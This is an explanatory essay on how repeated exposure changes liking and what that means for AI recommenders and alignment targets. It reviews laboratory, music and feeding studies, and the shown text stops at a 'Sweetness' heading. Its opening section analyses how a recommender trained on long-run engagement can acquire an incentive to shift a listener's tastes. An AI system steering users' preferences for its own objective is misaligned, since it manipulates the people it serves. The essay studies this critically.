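# Mere Exposure, Acquired Taste and AI Alignment: How AI Systems May Change the Preferences They Serve

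## The question and the ideas it depends on

People's preferences change with experience. People often come to like music, food and faces they encounter repeatedly, learn to enjoy some things they first disliked, and tire of things they once enjoyed. AI systems now choose much of what people hear, read and watch, and they make more and more of it, so they may change the preferences their builders designed them to satisfy. This matters for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, because its most common methods treat people's present preferences as a fixed goal.

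Suppose a listener pays for a music service and mostly plays the daily mix it makes for her. In January, about one song in twenty comes from an AI song generator. By December, it is one in two. She dislikes the first of these songs and skips them. Over the spring she skips fewer, by summer she has saved several, and in December she rates the mix higher than ever before. If asked, she would still say she wants music by human musicians.

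What the service should play to give her what she wants depends on how it judges her preferences. If it goes by her January ratings, it should play almost no AI songs, but if it goes by her December ratings, it should play plenty. If it goes by her stated view, it should play none, or at least tell her which songs are AI songs. The service also partly caused the December ratings, so they are weak evidence that it served her well.

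This listener is hypothetical, and several services are moving away from treating anyone like this. But AI-generated music is already plentiful. The French streaming company Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days in June 2026 they made up more than half of its new uploads, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Spotify removed more than 50 million AI "slop" and spam tracks from its recommendations within a year, according to McNeal's *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (2026). Tidal plans to delete 27 million songs and to reject new AI-generated ones from December 2026, according to Rogerson's *'Bye AI music'* (2026). YouTube Music only labels such tracks and leaves them in people's feeds, according to Bonggolto's *YouTube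 Music adds AI labels as synthetic songs flood streaming* (2026). A service that restricts AI tracks may still pursue AI music in other ways. Spotify reportedly plans to launch a paid tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

### Preference, liking, wanting and choice

A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as one song above another or human singers above generated ones. Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so researchers and companies infer it from ratings, choices, or what the person concludes after thinking it over. These methods can produce different rankings for the same person.

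Liking is the pleasure or approval a person reports when encountering something. Wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but wanting can rise while liking falls. For example, the listener may open the app twenty times a day and enjoy each song less than she did a year ago. A choice is the act of picking one of the available options, and it depends on what is available and how much effort it takes, as well as on taste. When she lets the mix run during a drive, the service logs forty minutes of completed AI songs, even though she just didn't touch her phone.

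Considered judgement can differ from all of these. A listener can like a song, then learn who or what made it and wish she had never heard it. The columnist Lee (2026), in *The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*, calls finding an AI song that an algorithm has placed in a playlist a "deeply violating experience". Her objection is to the song's origin, so it can apply even when the song sounds good. In a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people failed to label every song correctly in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. Random guesses would all be right one time in eight, so the test may have misled people rather than merely left them unsure.

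The follow-up survey shows how wrong people can be about what they listen to. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that 74% of music streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. Yet of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them. The two figures come from different groups, and a single track is enough to count. Saving a song without knowing its origin is also better evidence of a false belief than of a hidden liking for AI music. But a company that looked only at saved tracks would not learn that 72% of streaming users want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music.

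Some of the disagreement may lie within the person. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values. The listener might want something catchy right now, need music that helps her concentrate, think of herself as a supporter of local bands, and believe that musicians deserve a living. A single thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between these. Kanwal and Tran also note that people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher has them choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

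### What repeated contact can do

The mere exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more just because they have encountered it repeatedly, without any reward or argument. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, give the example of a user who does not care for sports content but begins to appreciate it as a recommendation system keeps showing it and it becomes familiar.

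An acquired taste is a liking, gained through experience, for something a person first found neutral or unpleasant. Coffee and free jazz are common examples. Exposure may not be the only cause, since coffee delivers caffeine and a jazz listener learns to follow what the players are doing.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. The response recovers after a break or a change of stimulus. Satiation is a short-term fall in enjoyment of something just consumed, such as a song on its third play in a row.

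Habituation can weaken irritation as easily as pleasure. Suppose the slightly glassy vocals of the AI songs annoyed the listener in January, but by June she no longer notices them. Her ratings go up even though she has not come to like anything new about the songs. Mere exposure, an acquired taste, or better song generators could produce the same rise, so the ratings alone are not enough to identify the cause.

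### How ratings become a target

Developers cannot write down what people want in a form that a computer can follow, so they use a measurable stand-in. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those marks, and adjust the chatbot until the reward model rates its answers highly. A music service can similarly record listeners' skips, saves and completed plays, train a model to predict them, and rank songs by the predictions. In both cases, the human ratings or choices become the alignment target, which is whatever the developers train or instruct the system to satisfy.

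The fixed-target assumption is that the preferences an AI system serves do not change or, in a weaker form, that the system does not change them. Kanwal and Tran find it in much of the alignment literature, which they say implicitly treats preferences as "stable, well-defined, and external to the system". Curmei and colleagues find it in much of the research on recommendation systems. They also mention models that make the weaker assumption, in which a user's taste changes randomly over time, regardless of what the system recommends. Even the weaker form does not fit the listener in the example, whose taste changes because of the system.

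The assumption is convenient because it lets developers test a new ranking method on last year's logs, as if the people in the logs would have reacted to songs the same way had they heard different music that year. Curmei and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be one reason such tests predict poorly how a method performs once it goes live.

Collecting fresh ratings and retraining would let the service keep up with tastes that change on their own, but it would not help much when the system has caused the change. In December the service would retrain on ratings that a year of its own mixes had helped to produce, and judged by those ratings, it would have improved.

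### The argument in steps

The case against the fixed-target assumption has two premises and two conclusions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Repeated exposure changes preferences. The most direct tests are experiments that control what people meet and how often: laboratory studies with images, words or music, and feeding trials with unfamiliar foods. Records of migrants and of long-term listeners help to show whether such changes last in ordinary life. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions, and each extra showing raised the rated attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03 points. If songs work the same way, a visible AI label might weaken the effect. Nor does liking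 have to keep climbing, since further exposure can flatten the curve or turn it downwards.

2. AI systems control a growing share of exposure. Usage data bear on this, and figures for supply can mislead. Although AI tracks reached half of new uploads at Deezer, they drew only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of the streams they drew in 2025 were fraudulent. The company puts the low share down to its decision to keep these tracks out of recommendations. If that is right, the low figure is itself a sign of how much a recommendation system controls. The premise also covers selection as well as generation: an algorithm that plays nothing but human musicians still decides which ones people hear.

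3. So AI systems change the preferences they serve. This is likely if both premises hold, but it does not follow automatically. A mix that plays what someone already likes may leave her taste where it was, the exposures may be too few or too varied, and she hears music in other places. Field experiments that assign people at random to different feeds can test the conclusion, and so can trials with chatbots and generated content. There is reason for caution. Curmei and colleagues note that audits of real recommendation systems have not found the strong polarization that theoretical models predicted. Approval does not simply follow supply either. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) covers surveys by the data company Luminate in which net interest in the use of AI in music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, while AI content was spreading on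 streaming services. Luminate measured attitudes to a practice rather than liking for songs that people had heard, so its result does not contradict the mere exposure effect.

4. So a fixed target is the wrong target. Here the evidence is partly mathematical, from models in which a system's actions alter the goal by which its developers score it. But the size of the change matters too. If tastes moved by a hair each year, a fixed target with regular updates would be a tolerable approximation. It also matters what has changed. If the listener has only learned to hear more in a style of music, the values behind her January ratings may be intact. And the conclusion does not supply a better target. Kanwal and Tran propose to govern how preferences develop instead of just satisfying them, which requires someone to decide which developments are acceptable.

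### Influence that pays and influence as a side effect

An induced preference shift is a change in a person's preferences caused by an AI system's outputs, whether or not the system gains from it. Developers' options for dealing with the shift depend heavily on whether the system gains.

Suppose that the music service trains its recommender to maximize listening hours over a whole year, and that people who like AI songs listen longer because a generator can produce endless songs to their taste. A strategy that moves the listener towards AI songs in the spring then scores higher by December than one that leaves her taste alone, so training will tend to favour it. Such an objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that it rewards changing the user's preferences. Training on long-run results is enough to create this incentive, even if no engineer intends it and the system has no concept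 of her taste. People can also change users' preferences on purpose. If AI songs cost the company less in royalties, its managers may decide to put more of them in the mix and wait for customers to get used to them.

Now suppose that the recommender ranks each song only by the chance that she will play it to the end tonight. AI songs fill the catalogue, so more of them appear in her mix, and her taste moves as before. Tonight's score doesn't count her future taste, so the shift is a side effect that does nothing to raise the score.

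The simplest model of mere exposure in Curmei and colleagues shows why this can happen under almost any objective. It describes a user's taste and a piece of content as two lists of numbers, π and v, and updates the taste after each exposure:

new π = old π + γ × (v − old π)

Each song moves her taste a fraction γ of the way towards itself, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, ten songs of the same kind close about 40% of the gap between her taste and that kind of song. The formula includes the songs the recommender plays but not its objective. The model also leaves out boredom, and Curmei and colleagues warn that it needs checking against real data before anyone applies it to a real service.

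Developers can remove an influence incentive by changing the objective, for instance by no longer rewarding results that depend on the user's later taste. Tastes would still change as a side effect. To deal with that, developers would have to measure how tastes change under different mixes and decide how much change to allow.

An influence incentive is not proof of harm. A language course gets more business when its pupils come to enjoy reading in the new language, and few of them would complain. Kanwal and Tran cite moral education and public health work on smoking as cases where institutions deliberately shape preferences for good reason. An unplanned shift may be harder to catch, since nobody may be checking for it. The listener's play history would look much the same whether the shift was planned or unplanned. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to read the system's objective,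 or run two objectives on the same catalogue and compare how people's tastes change.

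## Laboratory experiments on repeated exposure

Most of the evidence that repetition alone can raise liking comes from one experimental design, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc made standard in the 1960s. A researcher shows people unfamiliar things, some more often than others, and then asks them to rate each one. Everyday evidence is harder to interpret because people may see some things more often as a result of already liking them. For example, Zajonc (1968), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, found that high-school students in the American Midwest tended to prefer flowers whose names appear more often in print, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but people may grow roses and write about them because they already like them. The experimental design avoids this problem because the researcher decides how often each thing appears.

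### Zajonc's experiments

In the first experiment, 72 people came in one at a time, supposedly to learn to pronounce foreign words. On each trial the experimenter showed a card with a seven-letter nonsense word, such as "nansoma", for about two seconds and said it aloud, and the participant repeated it. Over 86 trials in random order, each participant saw two words 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice and two once. Two more words never appeared. Zajonc rotated the twelve words between participants, so that a word one person saw 25 times was a word someone else never saw, and the result could not come from some words simply sounding nicer than others.

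The experimenter then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad each word's meaning was. Words they had never seen averaged 2.56, a little below the neutral point of 3, and words they had seen 25 times averaged 3.61. Each of the twelve words scored higher among people who had seen it at least 5 times than among people who had seen it at most twice.

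Words get easier to say with practice, so the second experiment used made-up characters resembling Chinese ones, which participants saw but did not pronounce. The average rating rose from 2.67 for unseen characters to 3.78 after 25 showings. Guessing at a meaning is also not quite the same as liking, so the third experiment used yearbook photographs of male students and asked participants directly how much they might like each man. The average rating rose from 2.79 to 3.61, though the effect did not appear for three of the twelve faces.

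In each case, 25 showings raised ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale, enough to move something from slightly bad to slightly good. Much of the gain came early, because ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of showings. Each doubling added about the same amount, so going from one showing to two helped as much as going from ten to twenty. Ten more showings of a word that someone has already encountered a thousand times should therefore do almost nothing, and Zajonc cites an experiment with ordinary English words that found no effect.

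This makes it risky to multiply a gain per exposure by a large number of exposures. Curmei and colleagues take a figure of 0.2 points per showing from research on invented products. At that rate, 25 showings would add five points on a seven-point scale, far more than any gain in Zajonc's data.

### The size and shape of the effect

Zajonc's paper prompted hundreds of similar studies. *Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the first twenty years of them, found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. In a comparison of two equally large groups, one with high exposure and one with low, this would mean a difference of about half a standard deviation between the groups' average ratings. A randomly chosen rating from the high-exposure group would be higher than one from the low-exposure group about 65% of the time.

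The size of the effect depended on the kind of stimulus, how complex it was, how long each showing lasted, and how long people waited before rating it. It also depended heavily on the order of showings. Bornstein found a moderate effect when researchers mixed several items in one sequence, but no significant effect when each sequence contained only a single item.

A later meta-analysis looked at the shape of the curve. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, collected 268 curves from 81 articles. Where the data allowed, they fitted a parabola to the average ratings:

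liking = a + b × n − c × n²

Here n is the number of exposures. If b and c are both positive, liking rises, peaks at n = b/(2c) and then falls, in an inverted U. Montoya and colleagues found this shape for every kind of visual stimulus, and for showings shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) point out in *Discovery Dynamics* that the fitted curve for sounds was instead an upright U, in which liking first drops and then recovers.

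Positive values of b and c do not by themselves prove that people grew tired of anything, though, because a parabola has to turn somewhere. If liking rose quickly and then levelled off without declining, as on Zajonc's logarithmic curve, the fit would still give a positive b and a positive c.

A reasonable guess is that the effect of repeated exposure to a single item peaks at around ten or twelve exposures. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Headlines win elections*, conclude from earlier research that about 10 showings reliably produce the effect, that it can reverse for some kinds of stimuli from about 30, and that it is smallest at 40. The meta-analysis *Advertising Repetition* (2015) found that people's attitudes in advertising experiments peak at about ten exposures. Outside the laboratory, Sguerra and colleagues examined the records of keen listeners and found that their interest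 in a newly released song peaked at around the twelfth play. There is little data on higher numbers of exposures, however. The studies in Bornstein's review stopped at 21 showings on average, and a person can hear a hit song more often than that in a week.

The evidence on music is harder to interpret. Sguerra and colleagues also cite a review in which 50 of 57 studies of musical preference fitted the inverted U. However, the review counted a study as fitting if its results matched any segment of the curve, so both a steady rise and a steady fall qualified. Results from older classroom studies were also mixed. In a 1924 study that Zajonc describes, students heard jazz and classical records once a week for 25 weeks and came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change.

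### Why repetition might raise liking

Gordon and Holyoak (1983) observed that people who watch a series of unfamiliar items are probably doing more than coming to like them. Psychologists disagree about which of the processes involved causes the liking.

Zajonc himself suggested that people are wary of anything new. If nothing bad happens the first time, they are less wary the second time, and their attitude improves. To test this, he showed 15 people nonsense words and measured their skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. Their reaction to each word shrank over the first seven or eight showings and then levelled off. A word that first appeared late in the session still produced a full reaction, so people had not merely stopped reacting to the task. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* cites some later studies that found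 stronger exposure effects in anxious people, as this account would predict, though at least one study did not find this.

Falling wariness can explain why liking rises but not why it would fall. Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory adds boredom as a second process. Habituation weakens the wary reaction to a new thing while boredom slowly builds, and liking depends on the balance between them. Habituation dominates early and boredom later, which produces the inverted U. The theory also suggests that liking for simple things should peak sooner, because people learn them faster and tire of them earlier, a point that *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* traces to experiments by David Stang.

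Other theories are based on fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. A face is easier to process the tenth time than the first. In the simple version, this ease is pleasant, and the pleasure makes the person like the face more. In the misattribution version, the person notices the ease, does not know its source, and concludes that they like the face.

These theories make different predictions about awareness. If liking comes from a mistake about the source of the ease of processing, exposure should work best when people do not notice it, since someone who remembers seeing the face nine times can attribute the ease to those exposures. Bornstein's meta-analysis supported this prediction, finding that items people saw without awareness produced substantially larger effects than items they saw consciously (reported in Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992, *Stimulus Recognition and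 the Mere Exposure Effect*).

Later experiments found the opposite. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) used a technique called continuous flash suppression to keep images out of people's awareness for a controlled time, and checked on every trial whether it had worked. Exposure raised liking only for images that people had consciously seen.

Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, had people hold the items in mind. Students watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever one of four letters came up. Four other letters appeared just as often, but the students did not have to remember them. Afterwards they preferred the letters they had rehearsed, by 0.34 standard deviations when they chose between letters and by 0.84 on a test of how quickly they paired the letters with pleasant words. Swapping which set needed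 the key press made no difference. With abstract images the gaps were larger, at 0.91 and 1.07 standard deviations. Because exposure was equal, the preference must have come from what people did with the items. The misattribution account predicts the reverse, because rehearsal helps people remember where the familiarity came from.

These accounts make different predictions about the listener with the daily mix. If misattribution is right, songs she barely notices in the background should change her taste the most, and telling her why they sound familiar should weaken the effect. If rehearsal matters more, a song stuck in her head should change her taste more than forty minutes of music she ignored while driving. Experiments since 2013 suggest that attention strengthens the effect, but they used letters and simple images, and no theory accounts for all the results.

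Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, offer another explanation. They argue that items people see often stand out from the rest, and that this raises liking. Liking should then depend on how often an item appears compared with the items around it. Using data from earlier experiments, they compared ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, of Chinese characters that people had seen nine times. The average was 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow had appeared three times, 0.20 when the others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others had appeared 243 times. Because those figures come from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven ran one that varied relative and absolute frequency separately. Relative frequency raised liking, and absolute frequency had no significant effect. If the same is true of songs, a listener's liking for an AI song depends less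 on how many AI songs she hears than on how large a part of her mix that song makes up.

The idea would also explain why Bornstein found no effect for items that people saw alone, with nothing to stand out from.

### Faces, smells and paintings

Some careful attempts to produce the mere-exposure effect have failed, although textbooks present it as one of psychology's sturdier findings. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022), in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*, wanted to help older people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents before they moved. To confirm first that the method worked, they ran four online experiments, each with 92 to 96 people, about half of them over 65. Participants saw 24 neutral faces up to seven times each, for between a tenth of a second and one second, and judged whether each was a man or a woman. After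 a five- to ten-minute questionnaire, they rated those faces and 24 new ones.

Repetition did not raise liking in any of the four experiments, for older or younger adults. In each experiment, the data were more than 16 times as probable if repetition had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor above 16). The ratings did show a known preference for younger faces, so the scale could detect at least some differences in liking. The small number of showings, seven, is a weak explanation for the lack of an effect, since much of the gain on Zajonc's curve comes from the first few. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to call one stranger more likeable than another without a reason. They also mention that most participants noticed the repetition, which would matter if the misattribution account is right.

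How much people like something to begin with also limits the effect of exposure. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had 40 people sniff seven felt-tip pens, six scented and one blank, in each of six sessions at least a day apart. On a scale from 0 to 600, lilac and shampoo became more pleasant by the last session, and leather nearly did. The cheese and faeces smells did not improve, nor did strawberry, the favourite at the start. Strawberry was still about 95 points below the maximum, so the limit of the scale does not fully explain why its rating didn't rise.

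The blank pen gained the most, 111 points. Delplanque and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure works best on neutral things. But by the end people also rated the blank pen as smelling stronger, so it is unclear what they had come to enjoy. No comparison group rated the pens only at the beginning and the end, so some of the change may come from people learning to use the rating scale.

The wider evidence on repeated exposure to things people dislike is mixed. Delplanque and colleagues cite studies in which it made people more comfortable with caged snakes and less averse to angry faces, and another in which unpleasant words came to seem more unpleasant. Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019), in *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, reported that unpleasant images also came to seem more unpleasant. The hypothetical listener disliked the AI songs when she first heard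 them, so laboratory research gives less reason to expect her to come to like them than if she had started out indifferent.

Repetition may also help people to see what is actually there in a painting. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting reported that viewers preferred the Impressionist paintings that books reproduce most often. He then showed students in a lecture course the lesser-known paintings more often than the famous ones, for a few seconds at a time and without comment. By the end of the course the students no longer preferred the famous ones. Cutting took this as evidence that exposure helps to maintain the artistic canon.

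But the lesser-known paintings were also good, and the students may have had time to discover that. In 2013 Aaron Meskin and three colleagues tried a similar procedure with Thomas Kinkade, a bestselling American painter of glowing cottages whose work critics tend to despise. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais did not show the same decline. If exposure only increased liking, students should have come to like the Kinkades more too. The result depends on the researchers' own view of which art is bad, and on a single painter as the example, but it fits other evidence that exposure increases liking less for things people find unattractive.

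Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015), in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, also found that repeatedly seeing a set of portraits was not enough to make viewers prefer the difficult ones, but having to evaluate the portraits repeatedly was. They think the viewers who evaluated the portraits worked out what the pictures were about and enjoyed having done so, which is closer to acquiring a taste than to mere exposure.

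### Headlines and votes

Pfister and colleagues tested whether repetition could affect a decision as well as a rating. Participants read 40 pages of an online newspaper from an invented country. Their task was to follow the share prices at the bottom of each page, and they could earn a 50-cent bonus for picking the best stock. A headline above the prices mentioned a politician called either Smith or Jones. One of the names, chosen at random, appeared in 95% of the headlines in three of the four experiments and in every headline in the fourth. Participants then had to choose one of the two politicians as the country's leader.

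| Tone of the headlines | Voters | Votes for the frequent name |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive | 88 | 81.8% |
| Clearly negative | 89 | 41.6% (not significantly different from half) |
| Balanced | 144 | 63.2% |
| Balanced, rival never mentioned | 143 | 69.2% |

The first result probably combines two effects, because the frequent name also kept appearing next to good news. The frequent name won by 63 to 37 when the headlines were balanced, which is a better estimate of the effect of repetition alone. Forty pages was a demanding test, since earlier research had found the smallest effects at that number. In the last experiment, people first saw the rival's name on the ballot paper, so they may just have picked the name they recognised.

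These votes don't show that people liked the politician they chose. In the two experiments with balanced headlines, participants rated the politician named more often as more active and assertive, which suggests that they inferred something about the person from how often the name appeared. They also knew nothing about the politicians' parties, policies or histories. Voters in real campaigns have this information, and repeated exposure seems to have a weaker effect there. Pfister and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people who followed a politician's tweets for a month felt more warmly towards the politician afterwards, but the researchers found no effect on how they voted.

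### From single items to a whole style

The standard experiment leaves out much of what happens on a music service. Participants usually rate things they had no feelings about beforehand. Exposure and rating mostly take place in a single session, so the gain in liking could fade within days. Participants also can't skip an item or choose another, as listeners can with songs.

The lack of alternatives matters because people do not always choose what they like best. Zajonc describes experiments by Albert Harrison in which one group rated how much they liked nonsense words, characters and faces, while another group explored them freely. The items the second group explored most tended to be those the first group liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. Zajonc's explanation was that people look at new things to find out whether they are safe. Whatever the reason, people who rate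 an item more highly once it is familiar may still pick something new over it.

A song generator never has to play the same song twice, so a listener could hear hundreds of AI songs without hearing any of them ten or twelve times, the point at which liking seems to peak. Mere exposure would then shift her taste only if liking carried over from the songs she has heard to similar ones. Zajonc listed this carryover among the open questions in 1968, and researchers have tested it much less often than the basic effect.

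The evidence is mixed on whether repeated exposure builds a taste for a style. Kirby describes a 2000 study by Zajonc and two colleagues in which repeated exposure also raised liking for new items that looked similar, and even for some that did not. The effect on dissimilar items looks more like a general lift in mood than a taste for a particular style. Belke and colleagues tested whether their exposure effect carried over to new portraits in the same artists' styles, and concluded that viewers had not simply adapted to the look of a style.

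Repeating a type of music can even make people like it less. In one experiment in *Changing the Tune*, listeners heard music expressing one emotion up to eight times before hearing music that expressed a contrasting one. The more often they had heard the first emotion, the less they liked music expressing it, and after eight presentations they clearly preferred the contrasting music. This happened within a single session, so it may have been satiation that would fade overnight. Still, liking for a style can fall over the same number of exposures that would normally increase liking for a single picture or word.

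## Feeding trials on acquired tastes

Feeding trials run for weeks or months, so they can show how long a change in liking takes in ordinary life and whether it lasts, which single-session laboratory experiments cannot. Researchers know which food they gave each person, how much and on which days. They can measure liking and choice separately by asking people how much they like the food and weighing what they leave on the plate.

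Foods also differ in whether people like them from birth. Liem and Russell (2019) report in *The Influence of Taste Liking* that newborns like sweetness, grimace at bitterness and are mostly indifferent to salt, which they come to prefer at about four to six months. Trials with vegetables therefore test how far experience can change a dislike, while trials with salt test this for a partly learned liking and trials with sweet foods for an inborn one.

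Feeding trials can reflect more than the effect of familiarity, though. Food satisfies hunger and affects the body after people swallow it, and children often eat it while watching others eat the same thing.

### Vegetables

*Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children* (Nekitsing, Hetherington and Blundell-Birtill, 2018) reports that young children need eight to ten tastings on average before they eat more of an unfamiliar vegetable, spaced at regular intervals such as once a week, though some need only five. It adds that parents often give up sooner because they take a child's grimace for a lasting dislike.

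Researchers often use artichoke, which few toddlers have eaten. Hausner and colleagues gave 104 toddlers ten servings of it and tested them again up to six months later. They compared plain repetition with other methods, such as pairing the artichoke with a flavour the children already liked. *Optimising Repeated Exposure* (Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues, 2021) reports that both repetition and pairing made children more willing to eat artichoke, that repetition worked best, and that the effect seemed to last.

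A British trial of artichoke purée with 72 children also found no benefit from adding sweetness or extra calories. Three servings of the plain purée were enough to raise intake, and the gain was still there five weeks later. However, the children also came to eat more of a carrot purée included only for comparison. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* (Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues, 2017) describes this trial and a larger one with 332 children in three countries. In the larger trial, some children learned to eat the artichoke, some cleared their plates throughout and some hardly ate any. So although the average is eight to ten tastings, some children need none, and ten are not enough for others.

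Children apparently have to taste a food before exposure makes them like its taste. Mura Paroche and colleagues describe an experiment in which 43 young children either looked at unfamiliar fruits or tasted them, up to 15 times each. Looking at the fruits made the children prefer their appearance, but this preference disappeared when they judged the same fruits by taste. One explanation is that children learn that a food is safe by eating it and not getting sick, which is close to Zajonc's idea that exposure reduces wariness.

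Karagiannaki and colleagues tested whether the spacing of servings matters. They served grated daikon, a white radish, seven times to children aged three to six, either twice a week, once a week or once a fortnight. A control group took part only in the test sessions. The analysis covered 159 children. They rated the daikon by choosing one of three smiley faces, scored from 1 to 3, and could eat up to 200 grams of it in each test.

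| Group | Liking: before, after, six months later | Grams eaten: before, after, six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 2.0, 2.6, 2.5 | 30, 61, 110 |
| Once a week | 2.0, 2.6, 2.8 | 9, 64, 82 |
| Once a fortnight | 1.9, 2.7, 2.7 | 15, 75, 90 |
| Control | 2.0, 2.5, 2.7 | 13, 35, 85 |

During the seven servings, intake rose until about the fourth and then levelled off. The twice-weekly group reached its fourth serving in about two weeks and the fortnightly group in about six, so the number of tastings seems to have mattered more than the time between them. By the seventh serving, the twice-weekly group's intake had dropped from 57 grams to 42, while the fortnightly group's had reached its highest level, 68 grams. Karagiannaki and colleagues suspect that the twice-weekly group ate less because they were bored with the food.

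Just after the servings, the three groups had increased their intake by 31 to 60 grams, compared with 22 grams in the control group. Six months later the control group had caught up, with a gain of 72 grams compared with 73 to 80 in the others. Karagiannaki and colleagues conclude that the few tastings in the test sessions may have been enough to increase intake. They also concede that the children may have eaten more because they had grown.

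In a longer American trial, the Colorado LEAP study, preschool children tasted jicama, a crisp root vegetable, during a 12-week programme that also included puppet shows and games. Two years later they ate an average of 37 grams of it, compared with 20 grams for children who had not taken part. But both groups had also come to eat more edamame, which the programme did not serve. In *To Taste or Not to Taste*, Johnson and Johnson (2025) attribute the difference in jicama to exposure and the general rise to growing up.

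Willingness to try a food can also rise while liking stays the same. Johnson and Johnson describe an eight-month study in Head Start, the US preschool programme for low-income families. One centre added certain fruits and vegetables to its menus twice a week. Its children became more willing to try three of nine foods (turnip, rutabaga and beet) than children at a centre that did not change its menus, but they did not like any of the vegetables more. When the researchers added lessons with books, crafts and tastings, children became more willing to try six foods, and they liked sweet potato, turnip and berries more than children at the comparison centre did. The lessons may have helped, but the study was too small to show that they worked better than the menus alone.

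The results may differ from those of the artichoke trials because children don't necessarily eat turnip when it is on the menu. A music service has a similar problem in interpreting its logs, because a song that the listener skips after three seconds counts as served even though she has barely heard it.

A taste for one vegetable does not reliably spread to others. Daikon had no consistent effect on children's liking for broccoli, cauliflower, celeriac or beetroot, although broccoli and cauliflower belong to the same plant family as daikon and share some of its aroma compounds. Nekitsing and colleagues found no evidence that repeatedly serving a single vegetable helps children accept any other, though they mention some wider effects when children taste a variety. In a Dutch trial, babies who had eaten fruit purées for 18 days ate no more green beans on day 19 than other babies had eaten on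 their first day. The effect may carry over only between more similar foods. One study that Mura Paroche and colleagues describe found that babies fed one fruit or vegetable ate more of the same food from another brand and of similar foods, but not of different ones.

### Salt

Experience can also change how much of a taste people want in foods they already eat. *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982) describes young adults who ate a low-sodium diet for five months. The level of salt they found most pleasant in soup and crackers fell, but it did not change in a comparison group that ate as usual. The crackers also began to taste saltier to the low-sodium group.

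*Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986) followed adults for a year and let them salt a cream soup to their liking. They preferred 0.72% salt at the start and 0.33% by week 24. They also rated very salty soup lower and mild soup higher. Their preferences had settled at a lower level after about three months.

*Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* (Ponzo, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shift generally takes 4 to 12 weeks, although it also cites a study in which eight days of less salty food had some effect. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, mentions earlier signs that people on a low-sodium diet find salty food more pleasant at first and less pleasant only later. A trial that stopped after a week or two could therefore show the opposite of the longer-term effect.

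Not every trial found a shift. In *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987), eleven students ate all their meals at a research centre, which cut the sodium in their food by about half for ten weeks. They had salt shakers, which the researchers weighed without telling them. The students replaced less than a fifth of the missing sodium, and their taste for salt did not change. The group was small, and the shakers may help explain the result. Liem and Russell point out that salt on the surface of food is easier to taste than salt inside it. A light sprinkling may therefore have kept the meals tasting nearly as salty as before.

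Eating less salt changes both what the tongue tastes and how much sodium the body contains, and either could shift a person's preference for salt. In *Encapsulated sodium supplementation of 4weeks does not alter salt taste preferences*, Bolhuis, Gijsbers and colleagues separated the two by giving people sodium in capsules, which they could not taste. The 26 participants had raised blood pressure and ate a controlled diet low in sodium and potassium for 13 weeks. Each took sodium capsules and potassium capsules at different times, so the researchers could compare the same person with and without extra sodium.

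The extra sodium did not change their preference for salt. This counts against the body's sodium level controlling the preference, at least over four weeks, and makes taste in the mouth the more likely cause, though it does not prove this directly. Micarelli, Malacrida and colleagues (2021) report in *Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception* that responses to salt did not change over the trial as a whole, even though the participants tasted a low-salt diet for 13 weeks. If tasting less salt were always enough to lower the preference, theirs should have fallen whatever was in the capsules.

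### Sweetness

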